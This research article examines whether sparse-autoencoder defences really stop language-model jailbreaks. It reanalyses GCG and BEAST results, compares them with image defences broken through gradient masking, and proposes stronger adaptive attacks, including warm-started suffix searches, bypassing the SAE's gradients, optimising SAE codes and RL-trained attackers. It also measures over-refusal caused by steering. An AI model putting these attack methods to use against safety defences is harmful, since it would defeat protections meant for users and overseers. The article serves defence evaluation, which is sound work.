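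Gradient masking may still inflate the measured robustness. A blocked value has a gradient of zero, and Amini and colleagues add the blocking step after training partly because those zeros would stop the network from learning. The same zeros can hinder an attacker who follows gradients. Amini and colleagues also chose the α that gave the highest measured robustness while keeping ordinary accuracy, which could favour a setting that hides gradients. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack that partly guards against this, but that attack is not tailored to the defence.

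No one seems to have published an attack designed specifically for MeanSparse. The closest test is in *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026), which included MeanSparse among several defended models. Its attack shapes the changes to an image to match patterns such as edges and textures. The attack did about as well as AutoAttack on the model used to build the images. On other defended models, the same images had an average success rate of 63.4% on ImageNet, against 30.9% for AutoAttack. But the attack uses a different limit on the size of the changes, the averages cover several defences, and it doesn't target MeanSparse's blocked regions. It is still unknown whether MeanSparse's extra two points would survive an attack designed for it.

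### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Averaging gradients over nearby points worked very well against k-winners-take-all, but it is harder to use on text because a jailbreak attack has to swap whole tokens, while an image attack can make small, continuous changes. An attacker can average gradients over nearby activations, but still has to find text that produces the activations the averaged gradient points towards.

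A low success rate against a defended model is much harder to interpret when the attack often fails without the defence. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on undefended image classifiers, so any large drop had to come from the defence. In Saiyed and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded only about half the time on undefended language models, and BEAST succeeded much less often.

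The warning signs become ambiguous for the same reason. A gradient-free attack might beat GCG because the defence masks gradients, or because GCG is poor at searching through text. More steps might keep helping on any model. The test with unlimited changes doesn't carry over to text, because an image attacker can always substitute a picture of something else, but there may be no prompt that makes a language model give a particular harmful answer. In text, these signs still show that the search was inadequate, but they are weaker evidence of the cause.

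Jailbreakers have more freedom than image attackers, because they can rewrite the whole prompt without keeping it close to an original. But the defender's task is easier in one respect, because a jailbreak defence succeeds whenever the model doesn't give the harmful answer, whatever it produces instead. MagNet had to restore each image well enough for the classifier to name the right class, or else recognise it as an attack. A crude bottleneck could therefore stop jailbreaks even if it would be useless for protecting an image classifier.

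Attackers also broke the image defences with existing tools. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen by applying known techniques more carefully. Attackers of language models don't yet have equally dependable search methods, so an SAE defence could go unbroken for years without being any stronger than MagNet.

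## Were the attacks on SAE-defended models strong enough?

Attackers broke the MagNet and k-winners-take-all defences within about a year, but between April and November 2026 nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Saiyed and colleagues' results on SAE replacement, or a prompt attack designed for their defence. The closest work, by Ahlers and colleagues, involves a tampered SAE, which is a different threat from a user writing clever prompts.

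The published results still allow a partial check, because the paper's appendix gives attack success rates for each model. Most of the averages, ratios and maxima below are not in the paper but can be calculated from its appendix.

### GCG worked on Gemma and failed on Llama

The fairest starting point compares each version of a model under GCG suffixes optimised on that same version ("own suffixes").

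| Model | Undefended, own suffixes | Defended, own suffixes | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.2% | 23.9% | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.3% | 38.1% | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 41.5% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 14.2% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 5.5% | 7.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 3.3 |
| Mean | 58.5% | 23.2% | 2.5 |

The SAE seems to protect the largest Llama best, with a nearly eightfold reduction. But an attacker could more easily send the defended model the plain request or reuse a suffix made for the undefended model. The next table shows how the defended models fared in all three conditions.

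| Defended model | No suffix | Transferred suffixes | Own suffixes | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| Mean | 16.0% | 17.5% | 23.2% | 27.3% |

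On Gemma-2-9B, optimising against the defended model raised the attack success rate from 9.2% to 38.1%. A tester who had tried only transferred suffixes would have reported an eightfold reduction (77.3% to 9.2%), but the real reduction was at most twofold.

Optimising suffixes against the defended model made the attack less effective on both Llama models. On the 8B model, these suffixes succeeded 14.2% of the time, compared with 22.5% for suffixes borrowed from the undefended model and 26.1% for no suffix at all. On the 70B model, the borrowed suffixes succeeded more than three times as often as those optimised against the defended model. On Mistral, suffixes optimised for 500 steps succeeded exactly as often as the unchanged request.

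The borrowed suffixes are also 20 tokens long, so the search on the defended model could in principle have found them, but it settled on worse ones. The 14.2% and 5.5% therefore reflect how badly GCG searched and are weak evidence of how many jailbreaks exist. A transferred attack beating a white-box one is one of the warning signs from the image literature. In text, this can also happen because GCG is a poor optimiser. But GCG's own suffixes beat both alternatives on all six undefended models, though only narrowly on the 70B Llama, so something about inserting the SAE made the search go wrong.

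Chance is unlikely to explain most of this. If we treat the requests as independent, the success rates with the model's own suffixes and with no suffix differ by about three standard errors on the 8B Llama. On the 70B model, the rates with its own suffixes and with transferred ones differ by about three and a half. The reported standard errors imply that the transfer figure for the 70B model covers only about 145 requests, while the other figures cover 218. Even if transferred suffixes had failed on every missing request, they would have succeeded 12% of the time, still twice as often as the model's own.

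GCG might also have lowered the loss without jailbreaking the model, because a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely (a low loss) doesn't always produce a harmful answer. Xiao and colleagues also point out the reverse problem, that the loss can stay above zero on a request the attacker has already jailbroken. Computing the loss of the borrowed suffixes on the defended Llama would distinguish a poor loss function from a failed search. If their loss is lower than that of the optimised suffixes, the search got stuck, and if it is higher, the search worked but the loss was a poor predictor of harmful answers.

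One Llama result is puzzling and somewhat favourable to the defence. Suffixes optimised on the defended 70B model worked on the undefended version 42.7% of the time, almost as often as the undefended version's own suffixes. So the search found effective jailbreaks, but not for the model it was attacking. Perhaps the SAE neutralises that kind of suffix, but it evidently doesn't neutralise every kind, because the borrowed suffixes got through more than three times as often.

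### Scoring each model by its best attack

A real attacker would use whichever option worked best, so the last column of the table is a better estimate of the risk than any single condition. By that estimate, the SAE reduces the mean ASR from 58.5% to 27.3%, a factor of 2.1, and the median from 53.2% to 25.0%. The reduction on the 70B Llama shrinks from eightfold to 2.4-fold, and the range across models narrows to 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold.

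The defence looks about twice as effective on the models where the suffix search failed as on those where it worked. On the three Gemmas, where own suffixes did best, the defence cut their average success rate from 68.4% to 34.5%, a factor of 2.0. On the other three models, where own suffixes did no better than a plain request, it cut the rate from 48.6% to 11.9%, a factor of 4.1.

Qwen2.5-7B, which Saiyed and colleagues used for their depth tests, shows the same pattern as Gemma. Adding the SAE at layer 19 reduced the success rate of suffixes made for the model under attack from 58.8% to 38.2%, a factor of only 1.5. Transferred suffixes succeeded 32.4% of the time with the SAE in place.

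Comparisons between models need some caution because the choice of judge can create apparent differences. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had ASRs of 16.8% and 40.8% under a rule-based judge. Under a judge that assessed the content, the ASRs were 17.2% and 18.4%. The finding that a defended model's own suffixes were less successful than borrowed ones is less exposed to this problem, since both were tested on the same model.

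The twofold reduction probably still overstates how well the defence works, for several reasons. One is that the table takes the best average for each model, whereas the worst-case ASR counts a request as broken if any of the three conditions breaks it. The mean worst-case ASR would be 27.3% if the three always broke the same requests, and about 54% if they overlapped as little as possible. The undefended figure could be anywhere between 58.5% and 95%, so the ratio could move in either direction. But a company cares about the share of requests that get through, which could be higher than the table suggests but not lower. Saiyed and colleagues have released code and data, and scores for individual requests would settle this point without any new attack.

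The attacks also tried only one suffix per request, taken from a single search of 500 steps. An attacker could restart the search several times or ask for several answers to the same prompt.

The attacker also doesn't have to use suffixes. Saiyed and colleagues tried 1,500 existing jailbreak prompts from three public collections. The SAE cut their mean ASR from 23.2% to 16.0% when measured with the HarmBench classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% when measured with WildGuard. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Nobody wrote these prompts with an SAE in mind, so an attacker who refined readable prompts against the defended model would presumably do better. PAIR would be an obvious test, but Saiyed and colleagues don't report using it.

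### The headline figures come from slightly different data

The headline GCG medians, 55.0% and 19.05%, differ slightly from the 53.2% and 20.0% in the appendix. The p-value can help check whether this is only rounding. Saiyed and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every undefended result with every defended one. With six of each, there are 36 pairs, and the p-value depends only on how many are in the expected order.

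In the appendix, the defended result is lower in all 36 GCG pairs, because the highest defended result (41.5%) is below the lowest undefended one (43.1%). This gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.0022, but the paper reports 0.0087, which corresponds to 34 pairs out of 36. For BEAST, the defended result is lower in 31 pairs, which gives 0.0411, as reported. The headline GCG figures therefore seem to come from another version of the results. Compared with the appendix, the headline medians make the defence look slightly better (a factor of 2.9, against 2.7), while the p-value makes the evidence look slightly weaker. Neither difference matters much to the conclusion, but anyone replicating the study will need to know which version is right.

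A small p-value doesn't rule out weak attacks either. It means the drop in attack success is unlikely to be noise, but a search that consistently fails on defended models would also produce a consistent drop.

### BEAST adds almost nothing

Saiyed and colleagues rely on BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients, to rule out masked gradients. BEAST can only rule them out if it is a reasonably strong attack, and it wasn't in their experiments.

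On the undefended models, BEAST's own suffixes had a mean ASR of 20.4%, compared with 30.9% for the plain requests. Adding a suffix lowered the success rate on four of the six models. On Mistral it fell from 48.6% to 26.0%, and on Gemma-2-27B from 52.8% to 31.2%. The suffixes raised the success rate only on the 70B Llama, by less than one percentage point.

BEAST also succeeded less often than the plain request on the defended models, with a mean of 9.8% compared with 16.0%. The SAE reduced BEAST's success by 52% and the plain request's by 48%. These reductions are so close that the BEAST results can be explained without involving optimisation. The defended models gave fewer harmful answers even to plain requests, and BEAST's suffixes made both defended and undefended models somewhat less likely to give one.

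BEAST's search was also weak on the undefended Gemma-2-2B. Suffixes it built on that model succeeded only 13.8% of the time, while suffixes it built on the defended version succeeded 20.7% of the time when used against the undefended one. Masking can't explain the lower rate, because the undefended model has no SAE.

Other comparisons of attacks have found similar results. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) tested 14 text-optimisation methods on four recent open models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Each method got 15 harmful requests, three random starts per request and a computation limit roughly equal to one standard GCG run. BEAST, with Saiyed and colleagues' settings, ranked well below GCG. It builds its suffix one token at a time and then stops, so it used less than a tenth of the allowed computation. It ranked higher when the budget was small, because it makes quick early progress and then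 levels off.

More computation might not make BEAST effective. In *Claudini*, BEAST could repeat its search until it had used the full budget, and it still ranked 29th of 33 methods, while GCG ranked eighth. That test asked for random strings of tokens as output, which is probably harder for a method that builds its suffixes from likely text, and *Claudini* warns that a low rank there doesn't prove a method weak in general. BEAST's 89% success rate on Vicuna shows that it can work on lightly protected models, but on the models in this study it did worse than no attack.

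### The longer search leaves out the most useful number

Saiyed and colleagues also checked whether 500 steps of GCG were enough. They ran it for 500 and 1,500 steps on 50 requests, against Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Suffix optimised on | Tried on | Gemma, 500 steps | Gemma, 1,500 steps | Llama, 500 steps | Llama, 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Defended | 10% | 4% | 34% | 34% |
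| Defended | Undefended | 32% | 38% | 24% | 64% |
| Defended | Defended | not given | not given | not given | not given |

They conclude from the first row that longer optimisation alone doesn't easily get around the bottleneck, and that the defence "remains stable or even strengthens". The strengthening on Gemma is a drop from five successful attacks to two. More importantly, the extra steps in that row fitted the suffixes more closely to the undefended model, and there is no strong reason why that should help against the defended one.

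The second row is more informative. On Llama, suffixes optimised through the SAE succeeded on 12 of 50 requests, and on 32 when the search ran three times as long. With so few requests the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 14–37% and 50–76%, but they don't overlap. The search on the defended model was clearly still improving after step 500, where all the main results stop, so on this model they stop too early. Saiyed and colleagues describe the search as converging visibly more slowly with the SAE in place, so running the same number of steps with and without it doesn't make the searches equally thorough.

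But the 64% is for the undefended model. The text doesn't report how often the same suffixes succeeded on the defended Llama, which the search was attacking. A rate near the 14.2% of the main experiment would be the best evidence yet for the bottleneck hypothesis, because strong suffixes built specifically for this model would have mostly failed on it. A rate of 40% or 50% would mean that most of the reported protection on Llama came from stopping the search early.

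Running one search for longer may also be a poor use of extra computation. Xiao and colleagues argue that a deeper greedy search, which always keeps the best candidate so far, can miss promising regions, and that a broader search may do better with the same amount of computation. A search against the defended model that has settled in a bad region would benefit most from exploring elsewhere. Comparing three 500-step searches from different starting points with one 1,500-step search would therefore be useful.

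### What free-flowing gradients prove

Saiyed and colleagues respond to the suspicion of gradient masking by saying that the attacker has full access to gradients. This rules out only the crudest form of masking, where there is no gradient at all. The gradient can still omit the inactive features that an attacker needs.

Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the 14 methods from best to worst on each run and averaged the ranks. PAL, a variant of GCG that samples candidates slightly differently, averaged about 3, and standard GCG averaged about 4.5. RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, averaged about 5. A difference of less than 1.48 could be due to chance, so RAL did about as well as GCG.

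GCG can work with a poor gradient because it uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, which it then tests on the model. On ordinary models, random numbers in place of the gradient would have worked nearly as well. GCG's full gradient access is therefore weaker evidence of a strong attack than it sounds.

But this also helps the defence. If losing the gradient weakens the attack so little, masked gradients in the narrow sense can't easily explain a fall from 49.5% to 14.2%. An SAE that turned the gradient into pure noise should leave GCG about as effective as RAL. To weaken GCG further, the SAE would have to make the gradient worse than noise, or shrink the differences between candidates so much that testing them gives little guidance.

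It is quite possible that the gradient is worse than noise here, because successive gradients were much more alike with the SAE in place. At its usual settings, GCG shortlists 256 tokens for each position, about 0.2% of Llama's vocabulary. If the gradient barely changes, GCG keeps drawing from nearly the same shortlist, whereas random numbers would bring in new tokens. So if the gradient is worse than noise, RAL should beat GCG on the defended Llama.

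Sudden jumps in the SAE's output seem a less promising explanation for why GCG's search failed on Llama and Mistral. The Gemma SAEs come from a JumpReLU release and so have jumps, yet GCG worked best on the Gemma models. The Llama and Mistral SAEs have no jumps if they are ordinary ReLU SAEs, as the paper's formula implies. Missing gradients for inactive features could still explain the failure, because they occur in every type of SAE.

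### Tests that would separate a barrier from a failed search

Some useful tests need no new attack. The first two use prompts that Saiyed and colleagues have already generated. One would score the 1,500-step suffixes on the defended models, and the other would compute the loss of the borrowed suffixes on those models.

The next step could be to start GCG on the defended model from the borrowed suffix instead of a fresh one, and keep that suffix if the search finds nothing better. If the tester chooses between suffixes by the judged answers as well as the loss, the adaptive attack can do worse than the transferred one only by chance. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested other changes to the search on Gemma 3 12B, measuring how well the suffixes worked on 100 requests that the search had not used. Starting from an existing handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the median success. Changing the target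 from a standard agreeable opening to an answer that a jailbroken copy of the model had actually given raised it by more than half. Changing the loss made little difference.

Attack strength also depends on tuning. In *Claudini*, a standard automatic search over GCG's settings cut its average loss across five models from 4.43 to 3.26, level with the best untuned methods. Testers should tune attacks on the defended model, because settings that suit a smooth loss landscape may not suit a flat one.

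A tester could check whether gradients mislead the attacker by running the same optimiser three times, changing only the source of the gradient. The first run would use the true gradient, and the second would use random numbers. The third would compute the gradient as if the SAE were absent but measure the loss with the SAE in place, which is Athalye and colleagues' method for getting around shattered gradients.

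| Result on the defended model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The true gradient clearly beats random numbers | The gradient is informative, so a low ASR is better evidence of a barrier |
| Random numbers do as well or better | The gradient is masked |
| The gradient that ignores the SAE does best | The SAE hides directions that work |
| All three stall at a similar high loss | Working suffixes are rare, or the loss is too flat for any of these searches |

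The same comparison on the undefended model is a necessary control. The true gradient should outperform the alternative there by a moderate margin, as PAL beat RAL by about two ranks. If it doesn't, the optimiser isn't using gradients well enough for the test to be informative.

A tester could also average gradients over tiny random shifts of the input, as Tramèr and colleagues did to break k-winners-take-all. Text can't be shifted this way, but some optimisers do something similar by averaging the gradient over several altered versions of the suffix. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, ARCA does this with 32 samples and GASLITE with 10. Altered suffixes activate different features, so the average would include gradients through some features that are inactive for the current suffix. Neither method was designed for SAEs, but both are ready to use.

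The last row of the table is the hardest case, and more text attacks won't resolve it. The tester could instead search directly over SAE codes for one with a normal number of active features, at normal strengths, whose reconstruction makes the later layers give the harmful answer. This is much easier than searching over text because feature strengths vary continuously and the tester can switch inactive features on by hand. If the tester rarely finds such a code after thorough searches, the bottleneck blocks most harmful answers. If the tester finds one easily, any protection comes from the difficulty of writing text that produces the code.

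Such a test needs the control missing from some of Cui and colleagues' experiments, because someone who edits activations may be able to make a model produce almost anything. Comparing the successful codes with those of ordinary prompts would show how abnormal the successful ones are. An intermediate test could optimise the vectors that represent the input tokens, so that the attack has to work through the early layers and the encoder but isn't restricted to real words. It would be impressive if a defence withstood attacks on the codes themselves. If it resists text attacks but fails against optimised input vectors, its protection depends on text search methods staying weak.

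Li et al. manipulated an SAE's features with small changes to the input, which is some reason to think text can control them. The remaining step would be to search for inputs whose SAE codes produce harmful answers.

An attack that writes readable prompts would avoid the gradient question. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) shows a good way to build one. Its defence, a form of training, cut the ASR of fixed jailbreak templates on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 62.6% to 0%. The paper also uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker from scratch for every combination of model and defence, using 15 harmful behaviours for training and 85 others to measure success. An attacker trained this way against an SAE-equipped model would learn only from the judged answers, so a misleading gradient or a badly chosen opening couldn't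 hold it back. If it also did little better than the plain request, a failed search would be a much less convincing explanation.

Each setting of the defence needs its own attack. Derya and Sunar reran their attack against every recalibrated version of JBShield, but the published tests of SAE sparsity and depth did not do this. Those tests also show why every comparison should include the plain request. With the SAE at layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of requests without any suffix, while transferred suffixes succeeded only 6.0% of the time, so the suffix result alone would overstate the protection.

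## Do fewer harmful answers mean more refusals or a damaged model?

A prompt found by search can get past a model's refusals and still fail because the model no longer writes well enough to give a harmful answer. Attack success rate (ASR) counts this the same as a refusal. In this invented example, two defences face the same 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Refuses | Usable harmful answer | Useless or incoherent answer |
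|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Defence A | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| Defence B | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Defences A and B both cut the attack success rate from 55% to 20%. Defence A makes the model refuse more, while defence B makes it write worse. Nonsense is an acceptable reply to a harmful request, and Circuit Breakers produces it on purpose, but defence B would probably also spoil answers to ordinary users' harmless questions.

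### Harmful answers without any attack

Saiyed and colleagues' results for plain requests, with no suffix, are useful here because a failed search can't explain them.

| Model | ASR without SAE | ASR with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13.8% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 52.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 16.1% |
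| Mean | 30.9% | 16.0% |

Without an attack, the SAE roughly halved the number of harmful answers on average. If it had the same proportional effect under attack, the undefended models' mean ASR of 58.5% would fall to about 30%. It actually fell to 27.3%, taking the best attack on each defended model. So a general drop in harmful answers, unrelated to suffixes, could account for about nine-tenths of the average reduction in ASR.

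Individual models fit this pattern less well. On Gemma-2-9B, the SAE removed 94% of the harmful answers to plain requests but only half of those under the best attack. There is also some evidence against severe damage to this model, because the defended version could still write harmful answers. It gave them to 38.1% of requests when suffixes were optimised against it. Most of the drop to 1.8% on plain requests therefore probably comes from refusals. The answers may still have got worse, since HarmBench counts a clear attempt as harmful even if the result doesn't work.

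The rise on Llama 3.1 8B suggests a different kind of damage, where the SAE loses information the model needs to refuse but the model can still answer. The rise is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. If it is real, a poor reconstruction can make a model less safe.

Saiyed and colleagues don't report a general capability benchmark, which would help to show whether the model is refusing more or is damaged. They describe a trade-off between defence and utility across layers, but their "clean performance" is the attack success rate on plain harmful requests, and a model that produced only nonsense would get a perfect score on that measure.

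### The cost of replacing activations

Most studies of SAE replacement measure its cost in cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. They usually put the result on a scale:

score = 1 − (H_SAE − H_original) / (H_zero − H_original)

Here H is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction, with the original activations, or with every activation at that layer set to zero. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses this score alongside one based on KL divergence, which compares all the model's predicted probabilities with and without the SAE.

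The loss score can be high even when an SAE damages the model substantially, because the score uses setting a layer to zero as its baseline, and that nearly destroys the model. Suppose the loss is 2.0 originally, 2.4 with the SAE and 12.0 with the layer set to zero. The score is 96%, but the typical probability of the correct token has fallen by a third, from 13.5% to 9.1%. Gao and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 with their SAE inserted performed like a model trained with only 10% of the computation.

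In a 2024 result cited by Engels and colleagues, Gurnee also found that an SAE's reconstruction raises the loss more than a random change of the same size. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly perform poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so an average over ordinary text can hide much larger losses on particular kinds of text.

More recent measurements are mixed. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) took SAEs from the release that Saiyed and colleagues used for Gemma-2-9B and tested them on the chat version of the model. The SAEs scored well on loss, on encyclopaedia text and on a mixture that included chat conversations. This is good evidence that they don't severely damage the model on ordinary text, although the scores are averages over all 42 layers and use the forgiving scale.

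*Line of Sight* (2025) shows that a good loss score can be misleading. It inserted SAEs into a model that takes both images and text, and the loss scores were fairly competitive with those for text-only models. On question-answering benchmarks, replacing only the image tokens slightly reduced accuracy, but replacing every token reduced it to near chance, and the model failed to give coherent answers. According to the paper, this happened because the SAEs had learned mostly from captions and simple instructions, while the benchmarks used harder multiple-choice questions.

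The same could happen with jailbreaks. A request followed by a gibberish suffix is unlike most of the text used to train SAEs, so the SAE might reconstruct ordinary chat well and attacked prompts badly. That would lower ASR with little effect on ordinary users, but the protection would depend on the prompt looking strange, so an attacker could avoid it by writing in ordinary English.

Replacement might not have to increase the model's loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) introduces an SAE whose reconstruction scored 1.03 with 64 active features, meaning the model predicted text slightly better with it than without. All the existing SAEs in the comparison scored below 1. The method uses the next token when it selects layers, and the paper considers whether this could have produced the gain artificially. Such an SAE would be a good test of the defence. If jailbreaks worked as well with it as with no SAE,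 the protection that other SAEs provide would probably come from the information they lose.

### The cost of steering

Steering and clamping keep the reconstruction error, so any loss of capability comes from changing the chosen features. O'Brien and colleagues made Phi-3 Mini more robust by amplifying one refusal feature, but this caused large losses of capability.

| Measure | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
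|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard test set | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

XSTest's safe prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The system prompt made the model refuse many of them but hardly affected its knowledge or mathematical ability.

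The clamp both increased refusals and damaged the model. On the WildGuard test set, the undefended model refused 58.3% of unsafe prompts and 6.0% of safe ones, a gap of 52 percentage points. Clamping at 10 raised both rates and narrowed the gap to 50 points, and clamping at 12 narrowed it to 28. The model became more reluctant to answer in general without getting better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones.

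O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the clamped model's benchmark answers, so its scores fell because it got more questions wrong, not because it refused to answer them. On MMLU, which gives four options per question, it chose option C far more often than any other. As a control, the researchers amplified a feature linked to philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, and this could reduce scores even more. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents.

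They also tried a refusal clamp on Llama 3.1 8B. It widened the gap on the WildGuard test set from 57 to 68 points, so it helped the model discriminate on those prompts. But MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts reportedly rose from 8.0% to 60.7%. The paper gives exactly 60.65% for both the XSTest refusal rate and the GSM8K score, so one of them may be a copying error.

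Side effects like these are common. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently each changed the model's predictions and how much it disturbed other features. Statistics computed before steering, such as how crowded a feature's direction is, partly predicted the side effects. On Llama 3.1 8B, features predicted to have fewer side effects did disturb fewer other features, but on Gemma-2-2B the benefit was partial. A developer could use these statistics to avoid the worst features, but Duan didn't test whether doing so preserves benchmark scores.

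CC-Delta, which spreads a smaller shift over many features, does less damage at moderate strength. The table gives scores for the original model, the safest setting that kept each loss within 10 points, and the safest setting with no limit on losses.

| Model | IFEval (following instructions) | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.7 → 56.4 → 25.5 | 56.8 → 55.8 → 51.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 19.8 |
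| Gemma-2-9B | 81.1 → 71.9 → 24.3 | 72.3 → 69.6 → 41.5 | 100.0 → 99.9 → 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5 → 77.7 → 29.4 | 68.2 → 67.4 → 64.4 | 99.8 → 95.9 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.2 → 72.8 → 30.0 | 74.3 → 73.7 → 73.4 | 99.8 → 92.0 → 6.1 |

Within the 10-point limit, the models lost an average of about 8 points on instruction following and just over 1 point on MMLU. Fluency stayed high, so most of the safety gained at this setting didn't come from gibberish. Fluency measures how readable the answers to plain harmful requests are, and a polite refusal counts as readable.

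With no limit, Llama and Gemma-2-9B scored about 99 for safety because they had stopped writing intelligible text. Their fluency score of zero means that the judge found essentially every answer incomprehensible. Yet Llama's MMLU score fell by only 4 points and Qwen's by 1. Choosing one of four options is much easier for a model than writing a paragraph, so a stable MMLU score is poor evidence that a defence is harmless.

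Assogba and colleagues also found that safety rose roughly in line with the loss of instruction-following, and they suspect the two are linked. Many jailbreaks are instructions, for example to play a character or to begin with a given title. A model that follows instructions less closely may also fail to follow these, and so become safer without getting any better at detecting harm. General over-refusal seems to be a smaller problem. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, compliance fell more slowly than instruction-following as safety rose.

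### The verdict depends on the judge

Saiyed and colleagues also tried existing jailbreak prompts and scored the answers in three ways.

| Judge | Mean ASR without SAE (95% interval) | Mean ASR with SAE (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 23.2% (16.5–30.0) | 16.0% (9.2–22.7) |
| WildGuard | 44.8% (38.0–51.6) | 41.4% (34.1–48.7) |
| Refusal rule | 96.0% (93.0–99.0) | 96.9% (94.6–99.2) |

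The HarmBench classifier checks whether the answer clearly attempts the specific behaviour requested. WildGuard is a general safety classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless, so it can count an answer as a success even if it doesn't do what the attacker asked. The refusal rule checks for phrases in which the model apologises, declines or cites its guidelines, and counts every other answer as a success. The SAE removed 31%, 8% or none of the successes, depending on the judge.

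The refusal rule is too crude to show whether the SAE damaged the models or made them refuse more often. By that rule, refusals didn't increase, so the drop on the HarmBench classifier would have to come from answers that neither refuse nor comply, which would suggest damage. But even without the SAE, the rule counted 96% of answers as non-refusals while the classifier labelled only 23% harmful, so the rule may miss many refusals that are worded differently. The intervals for the two classifiers also overlap.

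Recent tests confirm that phrase rules are especially bad at judging incoherent answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The mean ASR was 96.0% with a phrase rule and 2.7% with a language model that judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 Vicuna answers the researchers reviewed, 31 just translated the request back into English. In another test, they sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times. Every request got at least one answer that the phrase rule counted as a success, but some of those answers were incoherent, and the stricter judge found a success for only half the requests.

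The stricter judge used criteria from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They argue that an attacker wants useful information, so a judge should score how useful the answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 3 for specific and 4 for convincing scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. Gibberish with the lowest ratings scores 0, the same as a refusal.

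Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a phrase-matching rule overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were within about 0.02. The phrase-matching rule also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" reports that jailbreaks can make models less capable. One experiment used Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores when applied to harmless MMLU questions.

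StrongREJECT is a good measure of how much help an attacker gets, but its combined score doesn't show why a defence works, because a refusal and a page of nonsense both score zero. Assogba and colleagues base their safety score on StrongREJECT, so models that could barely write a sentence reached 99.

### Measurements that would separate refusal from damage

The easiest improvement would be to report the parts of the StrongREJECT score separately. Readers could then tell from the share of refusals and the quality of the other answers whether a defence resembles A or B in the example at the start. People should also check a sample of the answers, since automatic judges make different mistakes on broken text.

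Souly and colleagues' experiments with Dolphin suggest a more direct test. A researcher could insert the SAE into a copy of the model whose safety training has been removed. This copy rarely refuses, so if its harmful answers become much less specific or convincing, the SAE is damaging its ability to write them. The researcher would need to check that the SAE reconstructs the copy's activations about as well as the original's. Adding jailbreak suffixes to harmless questions would test for damage that appears only on strange-looking prompts.

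Evaluations also need over-refusal tests such as XSTest and OR-Bench, because a defence can keep its benchmark scores and still refuse too many harmless requests.

Comparisons between defences should hold the capability loss equal, as Assogba and colleagues do for steering. For SAE replacement, the best comparison would be with cruder ways of distorting the same activations:

- **Random noise** adds a random vector of the same length as the SAE's reconstruction error.
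- **A low-rank projection** keeps the r directions in which activations vary most and discards the rest, with r chosen to give the same average error.
- **A partly random SAE** has an encoder or decoder that keeps its random starting values while the rest of the SAE trains.

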